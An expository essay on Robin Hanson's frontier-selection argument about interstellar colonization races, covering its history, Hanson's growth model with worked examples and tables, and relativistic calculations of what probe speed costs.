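# Selection for the fastest spreaders in interstellar colonization

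## The argument and the terms it needs

A process called frontier selection may shape how a civilization spreads between the stars. If many groups of settlers expand outward at different speeds, the lineages that advance fastest gradually fill the frontier, the outer edge of the settled region. (A lineage is a colony or spacecraft together with all its descendants.) The economist Robin Hanson worked out the consequences in *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998). In the paper, settlers race for star systems that nobody owns, and no authority can catch up with them to enforce rules. The winners are those who put the most resources into speed and reproduction, which leaves them little for anything else.

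The cosmic commons of the title are the unclaimed resources of space, open to whoever arrives first. Hanson pictures star systems and other places rich in usable matter and energy as oases in a desert, with almost nothing between them. Settlers cross the desert to an oasis, use up its best resources, and send descendants on to the next one. This worries people because much of the material can be used only once.

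### Two colonies

Suppose two colonies land on the same day in neighbouring star systems. They have the same machines and raw materials, and their craft fly at a tenth of the speed of light, so a hop of 10 light-years takes a century. They differ only in how much of their resources they devote to launching early. The first colony puts everything into mines, factories and launchers, and its craft depart after 50 years. The second also builds cities and an observatory and makes music, and its craft depart after 100 years. Every daughter colony does the same as its parent.

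The first lineage therefore moves 10 light-years every 150 years, and the second moves the same distance every 200. After 30,000 years the first has travelled 2,000 light-years and the second 1,500. Nobody has attacked the second lineage, and its worlds may well be better to live on. But its newest craft are reaching a distance the first lineage reached 7,500 years earlier, and they find the good systems taken. A traveller who visited only the frontier would meet only the first lineage, and might conclude that all colonists are like it.

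The numbers are invented, and the gap needn't be so large. If one lineage's colonies took 5 years to build their craft and the other's took 10, and each flight still took a century, their speeds of spread would differ by less than 5 per cent. After 30,000 years the faster lineage would still be about 130 light-years ahead.

### Probes that copy themselves

The settlers could be people, but most of the literature is about probes, which travel to a new star system, build industry there from local asteroids and moons, and launch copies of themselves. Hanson calls them "seeds". Others call them von Neumann probes, after the mathematician John von Neumann, who worked on the theory of self-replicating machines. Nobody knows how big one would be. In *Self-replicating probes are imminent* (2022), the space engineer Alex Ellery describes an early design whose payload was a 450-tonne robotic factory.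 Hanson's 2008 chapter *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* allows for any size from that of a grain of pollen to that of a battleship.

Self-replicating probes are attractive because the sender pays for only a few. In Ellery's calculation, each probe makes two copies and continues operating, so each generation is three times as large as the one before. After 24 generations the total is 424 billion, enough for every star in the Milky Way. Travel takes longer than replication, since crossing the Galaxy's 100,000 light-years at a tenth of light speed takes about a million years. In *The prospect of von Neumann probes*, an editorial from the same year, Ellery cites an estimate of 18 million years for low-speed probes to explore a significant fraction of the Galaxy. That is still a small fraction of the Galaxy's age, which is more than ten billion years.

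Ellery infers from the figure of 24 generations that evolution would have little time to act on the probes. This seems wrong for a frontier, because 24 of Ellery's 10-light-year hops cover only 240 light-years. A lineage that crossed the whole Galaxy in such hops would go through about 10,000 generations.

### Where the idea came from

In 1975 Michael Hart argued that if other civilizations existed, some of them would have reached Earth by now. The physicist Frank Tipler strengthened the argument in 1980 by adding von Neumann's self-replicating machines. Centauri Dreams' *Interstellar Probes Moving Beyond Bracewell* (2026) recounts that Tipler allowed such probes 300 million years to fill the Galaxy and, since we see none, concluded that nobody had sent any. Carl Sagan and William Newman replied in 1983. According to Centauri Dreams' *Science Fiction and the Probe*, they thought such probes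 were too much like viruses for any sensible civilization to build. They also thought that aggressive societies destroy themselves at home, so the ones that last long enough to colonize are peaceful.

Between the two, the physicist Gregory Benford came close to the idea of frontier selection. In a letter printed in Physics Today under *Extraterrestrial intelligence* (1982), he warned that self-reproducing machines would mutate, as living things do, and might end up competing with their makers for the raw materials of other solar systems. He argued that a wise society would keep them within a few hundred parsecs of home (a parsec is about 3.3 light-years). But he treated mutation as a malfunction to guard against, and did not ask which mutants would win.

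Hanson complained that astronomers in this debate were relying on intuitive theories of what societies are like. Some assumed that life fills every niche, and others that advanced civilizations outgrow expansion. On the first page of the 1998 paper, Hanson credits Carl Feynman with inspiring it by remarking that a selection effect might determine how colonists at the frontier behave in the long run. Such an effect would make the character of the typical civilization much less important. Even if Sagan and Newman are right that violent societies die out before they can leave, selection would still begin afterwards, among the descendants of the peaceful ones.

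Hanson had already used similar reasoning about patience in a September 1996 mailing-list post. He argued that among agents who discount the future at different rates, those whose rate best fits the available growth come to dominate. In March 1999 he reported that the astronomy journal *Icarus* had asked for a revision of the 1998 paper, and the 2008 chapter still lists it as a working paper.

### What selection needs

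Biologists expect selection wherever individuals vary, offspring resemble their parents, and the variation affects who leaves more offspring. Selection in interstellar colonization requires the same three conditions.

Variation means that some colonies must be more inclined to hurry than others. Hanson thinks that one or two colonists determined to win no matter what would be enough, given enough generations. Inheritance means that a daughter colony must mostly share its parent's habits, or a fast colony's advantage ends with that colony. A little value drift, a change over time in what a lineage aims at, supplies variation, but a lot of it destroys inheritance. The remaining condition, differences in success, fails if hurrying gains nothing, as when every colony can easily reach the same top speed. Hanson adds that the race must run for many generations before its effects show at the frontier.

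The argument so far could also describe weeds spreading across a field. The interstellar case is worse because two features of the setting prevent anyone from stepping in.

Hanson assumes first-come ownership. No one enforces property rights in an empty oasis, so whoever lands first keeps it. If someone could assign and enforce titles in advance, a colony would gain nothing by arriving early. It would also gain nothing if it could not hold the oasis after landing. Hanson addresses this with defence dominance, which means that holding an oasis takes far fewer resources than conquering it, because an invader has to haul its weapons across light-years while the defender builds on the spot.

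The other feature is light-speed delay. A message takes 10 years to cross 10 light-years, and the sender waits 20 years for an answer. Across 100,000 light-years, the answer arrives after 200,000 years, a large part of the time our species has existed. The delay is longer when the receiver is moving away. Suppose a probe flies outward at half the speed of light and breaks the rules when it is 10 light-years from home. News of this takes 10 years to get back, and by then the probe is 15 light-years out. A radio order to stop, sent at once, reaches the probe 30 years later, and the probe may ignore it. A police craft sent at the same time as the order, flying at 60 per cent of light speed, would take 150 years to catch the probe and would be 90 light-years from home when it did.

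Hanson thinks the home system can control its colonists while it is still growing and inventing quickly, because it can send later, richer and more advanced expeditions to overrun any deviants. Once growth and invention slow, pursuers lose this advantage, and the colonists furthest out can act as they please.

### Three claims in one

Hanson's argument contains three claims, and a reader can accept one of them without accepting the rest.

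If the conditions for selection hold for long enough, the fastest spreaders end up at the frontier. This is nearly true by definition, since slower lineages fall behind and are no longer there. Whether the conditions would hold, and for long enough, is open to dispute.

The fastest spreaders waste resources to stay at the frontier. Hanson's equations imply that, on average, only one probe from each oasis at the leading edge survives to settle a new oasis. If an oasis launches a million, 999,999 are lost. Frontier colonists also give up luxuries that would slow them down, and they neglect what becomes of an oasis after they leave it. But speed alone doesn't entail all of this. On his blog, Reflective Disequilibrium (2012), Carl Shulman contrasts "Locusts" with "Eudaimonians", who want to turn resources into welfare. Locust values are goals that favour only growth and taking resources. Shulman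 argues that Eudaimonians can also race at close to top speed, and start spending on welfare only when they have reached the most distant galaxies they can. On that view the two groups would share space almost equally, and the only loss would be what the race consumed.

The claim that regions behind the frontier keep its character matters most for how much of the commons goes to waste, because nearly all of the settled volume eventually lies far behind the frontier. In 1998 Hanson argued that colonists who fall behind keep their ancestors' preferences and rush off after the frontier, leaving something like the path of a wildfire, with the kindling gone and the slow-burning trunks untouched. In October 2000 the programmer Hal Finney objected on a mailing list that what colonists do once the frontier is out of reach has no effect on how fast it moves, so selection cannot shape that behaviour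 and the stragglers might do almost anything. Hanson answered that the crew of a submarine stuck on the sea floor with no hope of rescue will still behave like people trying to escape, because their ancestors' habits were formed where escape was sometimes possible.

The analogy fits the first stragglers well, but it is weaker for their descendants, who would have thousands of generations to change. By 2008 Hanson had come much closer to Finney's view. In the later chapter he grants that the race selects only weakly against leaving a few colonists behind, and that a few would be enough to turn the empty regions "lively and full". How those colonists lived would be somewhat arbitrary, but they would still descend from the frontier's winners, and defence dominance would let them keep out anyone who came later.

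### One AI instead of many rivals

All of this assumes there are competitors. In *What is a Singleton?* (2005), the philosopher Nick Bostrom called the opposite case a singleton. This is a world order with one decision-making agency at the top, which can prevent threats to its own supremacy and control the main features of its domain. A world government could be one, and so could a single superintelligent AI. Bostrom lists a colonization race that uses up the commons among the problems a singleton could avoid, citing Hanson. A commenter on the forum post *Relativistic Colonization* concluded that it would be better if powerful space technology did not arrive before a singleton.

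Hanson agrees that strong coordination would change the outcome. If a central government kept every colonist close to one standard personality for a million years, and each colonist helped to suppress deviation in its neighbours, its descendants and its own future self, that personality would determine the pace of colonization, however slow. Such a singleton might still choose to expand at top speed, but no rival would force it to.

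A singleton has to launch probes to colonize other stars, and it may stop being a singleton once it does. By Bostrom's definition, a world government is no longer a singleton once independent colonies exist within its reach, and a probe 1,000 light-years away, building and copying on its own, looks a lot like an independent colony. But Bostrom also counts agents who all hold fundamentally the same values as a single agency, so an AI whose probes all carried the same goals could remain a singleton even if they never exchanged a message. This depends on whether the probes would stay alike over thousands of rounds of copying. Copying errors and local decisions might produce enough variation to restart the race to spread fastest among the AI's own descendants.

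### The order of the evidence

Hanson claims only that his whole argument has at least a 5 per cent chance of applying well to at least 5 per cent of our descendants. The evidence for and against it runs from the abstract to the concrete, starting with Hanson's equations, which show what follows if his assumptions are true. Calculations of energy and speed help estimate how much a colony gains by using more resources, and game theory helps predict whether rivals who foresee the waste would still go ahead with it. Computer simulations can drop some of the simplifications, such as evenly spaced and identical oases. Laboratory populations, animal invasions and human migrations are real frontiers, though small and very unlike a fleet of probes. Observations of the night sky offer a check on whether this kind of colonization has already happened. Whether one AI's probes would diverge depends partly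 on how strong selection proves to be in all these cases. So does the value of the two proposed remedies, which are to fix a probe's conduct before launch or to police it afterwards.

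## Hanson's mathematical model of a colonization race

Hanson's 1998 paper shows how to calculate how fast the frontier can move, and how long colonists should stay in one place before moving on, from how fast a colony grows and how many probes are lost in flight. Most of its 21 numbered results follow from one equation and one condition. The algebra is worth checking because Hanson's own publication list classes the paper as neither peer reviewed nor edited, while it classes the 2008 chapter as edited.

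### What the model assumes

The main assumptions are these:

- Oases are identical and evenly spaced, and a colony works with one kind of resource.
- Technology has stopped improving, and everyone has the same technology.
- A colony launches all its probes at once, with the same speed and the same "hardness", which is Hanson's word for how well a probe survives the trip.
- Probes fly much farther than the gap between neighbouring oases.
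- A probe must commit to one target. If somebody else already holds that oasis, the probe is too weak to try another.
- Whoever lands first owns the oasis.
- Colonists share the same preferences and are risk-neutral. They care about the average number of descendants they leave, and don't mind if the actual number varies wildly.

Hanson defends some of these assumptions. Fixed technology seems plausible once the laws of physics are well known and engineers have explored most possible designs. Risk neutrality seems plausible because a lineage has copies of itself in many distant places, so bad luck in one place tends to cancel good luck in another. He admits that this fails for disasters that strike a whole region at once, such as a gamma-ray burst or a collision with another civilization's wave of colonists.

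The model also assumes that selection is complete and the fastest lineages already dominate the frontier. It does not cover how long this takes.

### Growth from one generation to the next

A colony lands, stays for s years, and then launches probes that fly x light-years at speed v. One generation lasts T = s + x/v years, and the lineage moves forward at an average speed of x/T.

After s years the colony commands a stock of resources, R(s). Each probe costs C, so the colony can launch R/C of them. Many die on the way. Let A be the number of probes a colony must launch for one, on average, to survive the flight, so that A rises with distance. The average number of survivors per colony is then

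G = R(s) / (C × A)

If a colony has 1,000 units, a probe costs 10, and one probe in 20 survives, the colony launches 100 probes and 5 arrive. (Hanson also allows for the time a probe needs to stop and for the cost of building launchers. He folds the first into s and subtracts the second from R.)

The frontier's speed, which Hanson calls w, is the largest x/T that any strategy can achieve while keeping G at 1 or more. A lineage with G below 1 shrinks every generation and eventually dies out, however fast its probes fly.

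At a stable frontier, G must equal 1, meaning that each colony leaves one surviving daughter on average. Suppose instead that colonies at the edge each left 5. One lineage could launch a few years earlier with fewer probes and still leave 2 survivors per colony. It would pull ahead while growing in number, and would soon become the frontier. Another lineage could then overtake it by launching even earlier and leaving fewer survivors. Colonists can keep trading spare daughters for speed until they have none left to spare, so on average all but one of the probes from each oasis die.

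This test differs from the one in Hanson's essay *The Great Filter*, from the same year, in which colonists who travel too slowly or linger too long lose out because others outnumber them. Under the frontier test, a lineage with many descendants can still lose to one that has few but keeps moving.

G = 1 is strictly right only for a flat frontier. A round frontier grows as it expands, so a few more probes must survive to cover it. Hanson writes in the 2008 chapter that colonists on a curved frontier would therefore stay longer and fly more slowly.

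### A worked example

Hanson leaves R, C and A as general functions, so an example has to supply its own numbers. Suppose a new colony starts with one unit of resources and grows at first by about 28 per cent a year, then more slowly as it uses up the best material. A formula that behaves this way is

ln R(s) = 27.6 × (1 − e^(−s/100))

where ln is the natural logarithm and s is in years. After many centuries R levels off near a trillion units, which is everything the oasis can yield. A probe costs 10 units and flies at half the speed of light. In every 10 light-years of flight only one probe in e (about 2.7) survives, so ln A = x/10.

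Setting G equal to 1 and taking logarithms gives the distance a colony can afford to fly:

x = 10 × (ln R − ln 10)

A colony that launches its probes after 20 years can send them 27 light-years. The flight takes 54 years and the whole generation 74, so the lineage advances at 0.365 of light speed. A colony that waits 100 years can send probes 151 light-years, and its lineage advances at 0.376 of light speed. The best wait is between these, at about 47.7 years. By then ln R is 10.47, so the colony has about 35,000 units and can launch 3,500 probes. The flight is 10 × (10.47 − 2.30), or about 82 light-years. One probe in 3,500 survives that distance, so one arrives, as the model requires. The flight lasts 163 years and the generation 211, so the frontier moves at 0.387 of light speed.

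The best strategy in this example is only slightly better than similar ones, since a colony that stays twice as long spreads less than 3 per cent more slowly. The colony also leaves almost all its resources behind, using only 35,000 units out of a trillion. This low use is partly a result of the invented numbers, because the example fixes the travel speed at half that of light and ignores the energy cost of going faster, which might give a colony reason to burn far more.

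### Tougher probes and patient colonies

Hanson's most striking result about probes is that far fewer tough probes can match a huge number of plain ones. If the danger is the same in every light-year, the chances of surviving each light-year multiply along the route, so halving the danger per light-year changes the chance of surviving the whole trip to its square root. If one plain probe in a trillion gets through, one in a million gets through when probes are twice as penetrating, and one in a thousand when they are four times as penetrating. A trillion plain probes are then equivalent to a million of the second kind or a thousand of the third.

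In the worked example, halving the danger would raise survival from one in 3,500 to about one in 59, so a colony should be willing to pay up to 59 times as much for each probe. If the tougher probe costs only 10 times as much, the best colony stays 73 years, its probes fly 194 light-years, and the frontier speeds up by about 9 per cent.

Hanson writes in one of his numbered results that the ideal trade-off between a probe's cost and its hardness is at least as steep as the total mortality factor, A. The algebra doesn't support this, because the equation just above gives the logarithm of A when the danger is constant. In the example, A is 3,500 and its logarithm is about 8, so a 1 per cent cut in the danger per light-year is worth paying about 8 per cent more per probe, not 3,500 per cent. The error doesn't affect the comparison between a trillion probes and a million.

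Hanson shows that, with constant danger in flight, a colony should wait to leave until its growth has begun to slow. Each stop involves a fixed delay, because a colony must grow from one unit to ten before it can build even one probe. If growth never slowed, it would always be better to spread that delay over a longer stay and a longer flight, and the colony would never leave. In the example, the best moment to leave comes when one more year of waiting adds 1.71 light-years to the flight, which equals the average gain per year since landing (82 light-years over 48 years). By then growth has fallen from 28 per cent a year to 17.

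Hanson also applies his model to the first departure from the solar system. If early colonists follow roughly the same strategy as those at the frontier, we should expect nobody to leave in earnest until economic growth here slows down, and over history it has mostly sped up. This conclusion seems less secure than his results for the frontier, because the first colonists wouldn't have been through any selection and their technology would still be improving.

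### The travelling wave and those who fall behind

Far from home the frontier is almost flat, and Hanson looks for a solution in which the whole pattern of settlement keeps its shape as it moves outward, as a wave does. In that solution the speed of the frontier obeys a simple rule:

1/w = 1/v + m/g

Here m is the rate at which probes die per light-year and g is the colony's growth rate at the moment of launch. The left side is the time the frontier takes to advance one light-year. On the right, 1/v is the time spent flying that light-year, and m/g is the time a colony needs to grow enough to make up for the probes lost along the way. In the example these are 2 years and 0.58 years, for a total of 2.58 years per light-year. This gives a frontier speed of 0.387 light-years per year, which agrees with the direct calculation. More than three-quarters of the time is spent flying, and a colony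 can't shorten that part by using its oasis's resources more carefully.

Oddly, colonists in the wave are therefore infinitely patient in one sense. They value an investment that pays off in 10,000 years as much as one that pays off now, provided the payoff reaches people who are then equally close to the frontier.

Most colonists fall behind the leading edge, on average a little further with each generation, because stars aren't evenly spaced and launches run late. Hanson assumes these colonists still want what their ancestors wanted, and asks which strategy gives them the best chance of having descendants near the front. G is now multiplied by Q, the chance of finding the target oasis free. In the wave, the colonists behind the edge grow in number even after allowing for failed landings. They stay longer at each oasis and put less value on being a light-year closer to the edge. If hardness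 is fixed, they also send more probes, at lower speeds.

They also spend more on finding out which oases are free. Hanson has a formula for this:

(1 − Q)/Q = ε × P/(1 − P)

P is the fraction of oases already occupied. The error rate ε is the chance that an occupied oasis looks free, divided by the chance that a free one does. If 90 per cent of oases are taken, a probe has a 53 per cent chance of landing somewhere free with an error rate of 0.1, and a 92 per cent chance with an error rate of 0.01. Good telescopes matter much more in a crowded region than at the empty edge, where every oasis is free.

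Colonists skip any oasis whose growth rate is too low to make stopping worthwhile, so some oases stay empty and slow-growing resources stay unused even after everyone has passed. The paper's predictions for astronomers rest on this result, because a region that colonists had already crossed might look almost untouched.

The worked example is sound only at the leading edge, not in this crowded region. If the danger per light-year is constant, as the example assumes, a risk-neutral probe would always choose to fly on rather than land among competitors, so no probe would ever land. Hanson calls this result nonsensical and concludes that risk neutrality is a bad approximation in that case.

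### How strong is the selection?

The table shows how much a lineage loses by departing from the model's fastest strategy. Just before every launch, the lineage gives up some share of its resources for other purposes, such as music or monuments, and then chooses the best stay and flight it can with what remains. The last two columns compare it with a rival that gives up nothing, after the frontier has advanced 100,000 light-years, roughly the width of the Galaxy.

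| Share given up at each launch | Best stay (years) | Best flight (light-years) | Speed (fraction of light speed) | Distance behind the rival (light-years) | Ground lost on each flank (light-years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.7 | 82 | 0.387 | 0 | 0 |
| 1% | 47.9 | 82 | 0.387 | 28 | 2,400 |
| 10% | 49 | 83 | 0.386 | 290 | 7,600 |
| 50% | 56 | 88 | 0.380 | 1,900 | 19,000 |
| 99% | 96 | 101 | 0.339 | 12,400 | 48,000 |

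A lineage that gives away 1 per cent of what it has spreads about 0.03 per cent more slowly. After crossing the Galaxy it is 28 light-years behind, a third of the length of a single flight. Giving away 99 per cent slows it by only 12 per cent, because a colony growing at 17 per cent a year soon replaces what it gave away.

A steady drag on growth sets a colony back more than a single loss on the last day. If the colony grew 1 per cent more slowly throughout its stay, it would have about 10 per cent less at launch and fall about 290 light-years behind.

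Selection can be strong despite these small gaps if the two lineages live close together. Suppose they share the same stretch of frontier, and the 1 per cent lineage tries to keep exactly the same pace as its rival. It then launches 99 probes, and leaves 99 daughters, for every 100 of its rival's. The ratio of its colonies to the rival's halves about every 69 generations, or 15,000 years. A crossing of the Galaxy takes about 1,220 generations. If the two lineages start out equal in number, the 1 per cent lineage would have one colony for every 200,000 or so of its rival's by the end.

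Luck weakens this selection. If each colony sends out 3,500 probes, each with a 1 in 3,500 chance of success, about 37 per cent of colonies will have no surviving daughters, however good their strategy. If a stretch of frontier holds only a few dozen colonies, luck could easily outweigh a 1 per cent handicap.

Lineages that hold separate regions compete only along their borders, where selection is much slower. Korolev, Müller and colleagues (2012), in *Selective sweeps in growing microbial colonies*, worked out the geometry for two strains of microbe growing across a dish. They assume that neither strain can enter ground the other already holds, which in space would follow from first-come ownership and defence dominance. The faster strain (speed v₁) gains ground sideways because it can run diagonally along the border while the slower strain (speed v₂) moves straight ahead. By Pythagoras,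 its sideways speed is √(v₁² − v₂²), which gives the last column of the table. Sideways gains are larger than the gaps in distance, but a faster lineage that started at one point would still win only 2,400 light-years on each flank from a rival that gives up 1 per cent.

On a round frontier, the faster lineage must spread all the way around the circle to enclose the slower one. Korolev and colleagues calculated how much the circle has to grow before this happens, and the required growth is exponentially large when the difference in speed is tiny. For the example's speeds, their formula gives a growth in radius by a factor of about 10^58 to enclose the lineage that gives up 1 per cent, 8.6 million for the one that gives up half, and 300 for the one that gives up 99 per cent. If the race began with a settled region one flight (82 light-years) in radius, that region would grow by a factor of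 about 600 before reaching the Galaxy's rim, enough to enclose only the lineage that gave up 99 per cent. The formula leaves out chance, which can wipe out a faster lineage while it is still rare.

The model implies strong selection within a neighbourhood and weak selection between regions. Waste of a few per cent would disappear within some tens of thousands of years wherever a leaner lineage lived nearby, but whole regions of the Galaxy could keep the habits of whoever set out towards them. *The Grabby Values Selection Thesis*, a later forum post that generalizes Hanson's argument, treats the existence of the selection effect as trivially true and leaves its strength open, which seems the right division. If probes flew close to light speed, or if colonies grew more slowly, growth would take up a larger share of each generation and thrift would matter more.

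### The colonists who stay

In Hanson's 1998 model, very few colonists remain at an oasis after the probes leave. Some stay by accident, and others because they live in fixed equipment, such as a launcher.

The 2008 chapter allows that a few might choose to stay, and that frontier selection acts against this only weakly. In the worked example, a colony with 35,000 units at launch could leave one unit behind, as much as its landing party started with and 0.003 per cent of its stock. If every generation did this across the whole Galaxy, the lineage would end up with about 3 per cent fewer descendants at the frontier than a rival that left nobody. One unit growing at a modest 5 per cent a year becomes a trillion in less than 600 years. A lineage could therefore fill an oasis with people while losing very little at the frontier, though doing so would not help it in the race.

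Settlers who arrive first can hold an oasis against anyone who comes later, so Hanson concludes that the decisions of the colonists who stayed put determine a region's long-run population. Each type's share of the local oases is proportional to how common its ancestors were at the leading edge, multiplied by how often those ancestors left settlers behind. If one lineage makes up 90 per cent of the edge and leaves settlers at one oasis in a thousand, while another makes up 10 per cent and leaves them at one in ten, the second ends up with about 92 per cent of the settled oases. Settlers who start early do better still, because they can send probes to the deserted oases around them before anyone else does.

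This greatly weakens the idea that regions behind the frontier keep the frontier's character. A lineage must still be at or near the frontier to leave settlers behind it, but which lineages do so then depends on an inclination that the race hardly selects for. Hanson leaves open how local selection would later affect the settlers.

Hanson estimates at least a 5 per cent chance that this scenario, including both the hard-driven frontier and the settled interior, describes at least 5 per cent of our descendants. Together, these minimums guarantee only that the expected share of descendants it describes is at least 0.25 per cent. Hanson still thinks the scenario is useful as a clear baseline for comparing others.

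### Limits that Hanson admits

Of the model's assumptions, fixed technology is the most obviously false at the start of colonization. While probes are still improving, a later departure might overtake an earlier one, and Hanson says that a model of the first colonists would have to include both technological change and risk aversion. The model also leaves research out of the later stages, because it assumes there is nothing left to discover. Colonists with infinite patience should value research highly, since a better probe helps every descendant who keeps up.

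The single resource is another simplification. Hanson extends the mathematics to several types of oasis and finds that frontier colonists choose the best type, while those behind accept worse ones as competition grows. But the extended model still describes each oasis by one stock that grows with time, and it spaces the oases uniformly. Real stars thin out toward the edge of the Galaxy, where Hanson expects colonists to slow down, build up stores before resources become scarce, and value dwarf galaxies as places to restock.

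Hanson's equations describe colonists who work out the best response to their situation. If probes instead inherit fixed habits, such as always leaving after 50 years, selection could still produce the average behaviour the equations predict, but the model's predictions about crowding and falling behind could be wrong. Hanson replies that the few colonists determined to win above all else would do the calculations.

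The model also does not include coordination. In March 1998 the computer engineer Wei Dai asked on a mailing list whether, if colonists cooperated within large regions, the pressure for speed would apply only at the borders and leave the interiors more or less alone. Hanson doubted that the interiors would stay untouched for long, but said someone would have to work out a model to see. The 2008 chapter goes some way toward Dai's idea by suggesting that intense competition might favour "threads", lines of colonists who cooperate closely with their own kin, keep outsiders away and avoid sending two probes to the same oasis. Cooperation on that scale would make the race more efficient without ending it. To end it, a government would have to keep control through what Hanson calls the crucial era, when rival colonists could first escape. In *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict* he suggests that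 a strong world government might ban distant colonies.

Hanson considers the possibility of slower second waves the most serious gap in the model. After the first colonists have taken the quick-growing resources and moved on, others with different preferences could follow and live on what remains. Hanson argues that the model can ignore these later colonists if they come from the same origin and move at much less than 79 per cent of the first wave's speed, because they would then have reached much less than half its volume (0.79 cubed is 0.49). The worked example does not meet this condition. If the second wave finds only resources that grow at 17 per cent a year or less, the rate at which the first colonists lost interest, its frontier would still move at 0.32 of light speed with the same probes. That is 83 per cent of the first wave's speed, enough to cover about 58 per cent of the volume.

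## Physical calculations of what speed costs

Hanson leaves open how many resources a faster probe needs, and the claim about waste depends on the answer. Rivals at the frontier have a reason to burn nearly everything they land on if more fuel always makes their probes usefully faster, but if the gain in speed soon becomes tiny, they could leave most of the fuel unburned.

### Turning mass into speed

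The most generous case that physics allows is a civilization that can turn any matter completely into energy, and Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, worked out how fast its probes could go. (Anders Sandberg was then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute.) The calculation uses the Lorentz factor, written γ (gamma), which measures how close to light speed a craft flies:

γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²)

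The Lorentz factor is γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²), where v is the craft's speed and c is the speed of light. At rest γ is 1, at 87 per cent of light speed it is 2, and at 99.5 per cent it is 10. A craft of mass m has a kinetic energy of (γ − 1) × mc², so at γ = 2 its kinetic energy equals its rest energy, mc².

Suppose the civilization has a total mass R. It makes a share f of this into probes and turns the rest into energy to launch them. The probes need (γ − 1) × fRc², and the energy available is (1 − f) × Rc². Setting these equal gives

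γ = 1/f, and therefore v = c√(1 − f²)

It reaches 87 per cent of light speed by burning half its mass and 99.995 per cent by burning 99 per cent of its mass. The table gives more cases.

| γ | Share of mass made into probes | Speed (fraction of light speed) | Launch energy per kg of probe (in units of mc²) | Launch mass per kg of payload, if the probe must stop | Years to cross 100,000 light-years |
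|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.15 | 87% | 0.5 | 0.15 | 1.7 | 200,000 |
| 2 | 50% | 0.866 | 1 | 3.7 | 115,500 |
| 3 | 33% | 0.943 | 2 | 5.8 | 106,100 |
| 3.7 | 27% | 0.963 | 2.7 | 7.3 | 103,900 |
| 10 | 10% | 0.995 | 9 | 19.9 | 100,500 |
| 100 | 1% | 0.99995 | 99 | 200 | 100,005 |

The figure of 3.7 comes from Sandberg's plan for settling a whole sphere of space. Probes bound for nearer targets fly more slowly so that all arrive at the same time, and only those bound for the edge go at nearly light speed. A civilization that follows this plan can make at most 27 per cent of its mass into probes, and 1/0.27 is 3.7.

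Increasing γ from 3.7 to 10 multiplies the energy by 3.3 and saves about 3,400 years, or 3 per cent, on a 100,000-light-year flight. Increasing γ from 10 to 100 multiplies the energy by another 11 and saves a further 500 years.

These savings are a small share of the trip, but under first-come ownership a probe gets the whole oasis whether it arrives 500 years early or one day early. Sandberg calculates that on a trip of a billion light-years, waiting a year to launch is worthwhile if it adds even a billionth of light speed. If two groups start together and one has more resources, it can send probes of the same mass to all the same targets with a slightly higher γ and win every one. Diminishing returns alone therefore don't end the race. Either probes must reach a speed beyond which nobody can usefully push them, or the resources needed to win must be small compared with the prize.

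### Stopping at the other end

A launcher at home can accelerate a probe, but the probe has to carry its own means of stopping. Even with a perfect engine, whose exhaust is pure light, its launch mass must be γ(1 + v/c) times the payload, which is 3.7 times at γ = 2, 5.8 times at γ = 3 and 19.9 times at γ = 10. Including the energy to accelerate this braking fuel, the launch energy for each kilogram delivered rises about ninefold between γ = 3.7 and γ = 10, and the same stock of matter delivers about one-seventh as many payloads.

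Engines that physicists know how to describe in more detail do much worse. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, worked out how much a probe would have to weigh at launch to bring a 30-gram replicator (the part that builds the new colony) to a stop:

| Speed to lose | Antimatter rocket | Fusion rocket | Fission rocket |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of light speed | 79 grams | 20 kg | 31 tonnes |
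| 80% | 208 grams | 13.6 tonnes | 32 million tonnes |
| 99% | 3.2 kg | 1.3 billion tonnes | 2.9 × 10²⁴ tonnes |

The last figure is more than the mass of Jupiter, spent on delivering 30 grams.

Nobody can build any of these craft yet. Bailer-Jones (2026) explains in *The Physics of Interstellar Travel* that a rocket that stops needs the square of the mass ratio of one that flies past with the same engine, so a ratio of 100 becomes 10,000. Daedalus, a British fusion rocket designed in the 1970s, would weigh more than 50,000 tonnes at launch and carry 450 tonnes past Barnard's Star, six light-years away, at 12 per cent of light speed. Its exhaust would leave at 3.3 per cent of light speed. Stopping there with the same engine would multiply the launch mass by about 42, to about two million tonnes.

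Burning more fuel makes the most difference for rockets like this. Giving a Daedalus that stops at its destination 1,000 times as much fuel would raise its cruising speed from about 12 to about 24 per cent of light speed and halve its flight times. The extra fuel would be about two billion tonnes, roughly the mass of an asteroid a kilometre across. A colony could burn that much many times over without noticeably depleting a planet, and it would have a much stronger incentive to do so than a colony whose probes already fly at γ = 3.7. Sandberg's reassuring results depend on engines far better than Daedalus's, or on some way of stopping without a rocket.

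In theory, sails could reduce the fuel a spacecraft has to carry. A magnetic sail is a loop of superconducting wire that slows a craft as its field drags on the thin gas between the stars. According to Bailer-Jones, it would be tens or hundreds of kilometres across and weigh tonnes, so it suits only heavy craft. A laser sail, pushed by light beamed from home, needs no launch fuel on board but has no means of braking. It is also inefficient at low speeds. Bailer-Jones calculates that a 10-gram sail must receive about 11 gigawatt-hours to reach 8.5 per cent of light speed, and only about a twelfth of that becomes the sail's kinetic energy.

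These amounts of energy are small for a large civilization. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) gives the kinetic energy of a 10-kilogram probe as 4.5 × 10¹³ joules at 1 per cent of light speed and on the order of 10¹⁵ at 10 per cent. A civilization using 10¹⁶ watts, the low end of the paper's range for one that controls its planet's whole energy supply, would produce either amount in less than a second. *Pulsars as natural launchers of interstellar probes* (2026) suggests that a young pulsar, the fast-spinning remnant of an exploded star, might fling away small, electrically charged probes. Such a pulsar can give off more than 10³¹ watts, about 26,000 times the Sun's output. If this launch method worked, a colony's speed would depend partly on whether it was near a pulsar, and less on how much of its oasis it was prepared to burn.

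*Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) reports that the choice of propulsion changes the time to colonize the Galaxy by only about a factor of 100. That difference matters little to the question of why aliens have not arrived in ten billion years, but it would decide a race between colonists. Hanson's model avoids such differences by giving every colonist the same technology.

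### Dust, gas and the speed ceiling

At high speed a dust grain hits a probe like a bomb. Sandberg assumes that a probe cannot survive an impact that carries more energy than the chemical bonds holding it together, which for diamond is about 66 million joules per kilogram. For a probe of mass m and a grain of mass M, the limit is

γ = 1 + (66 million J/kg × m)/(Mc²)

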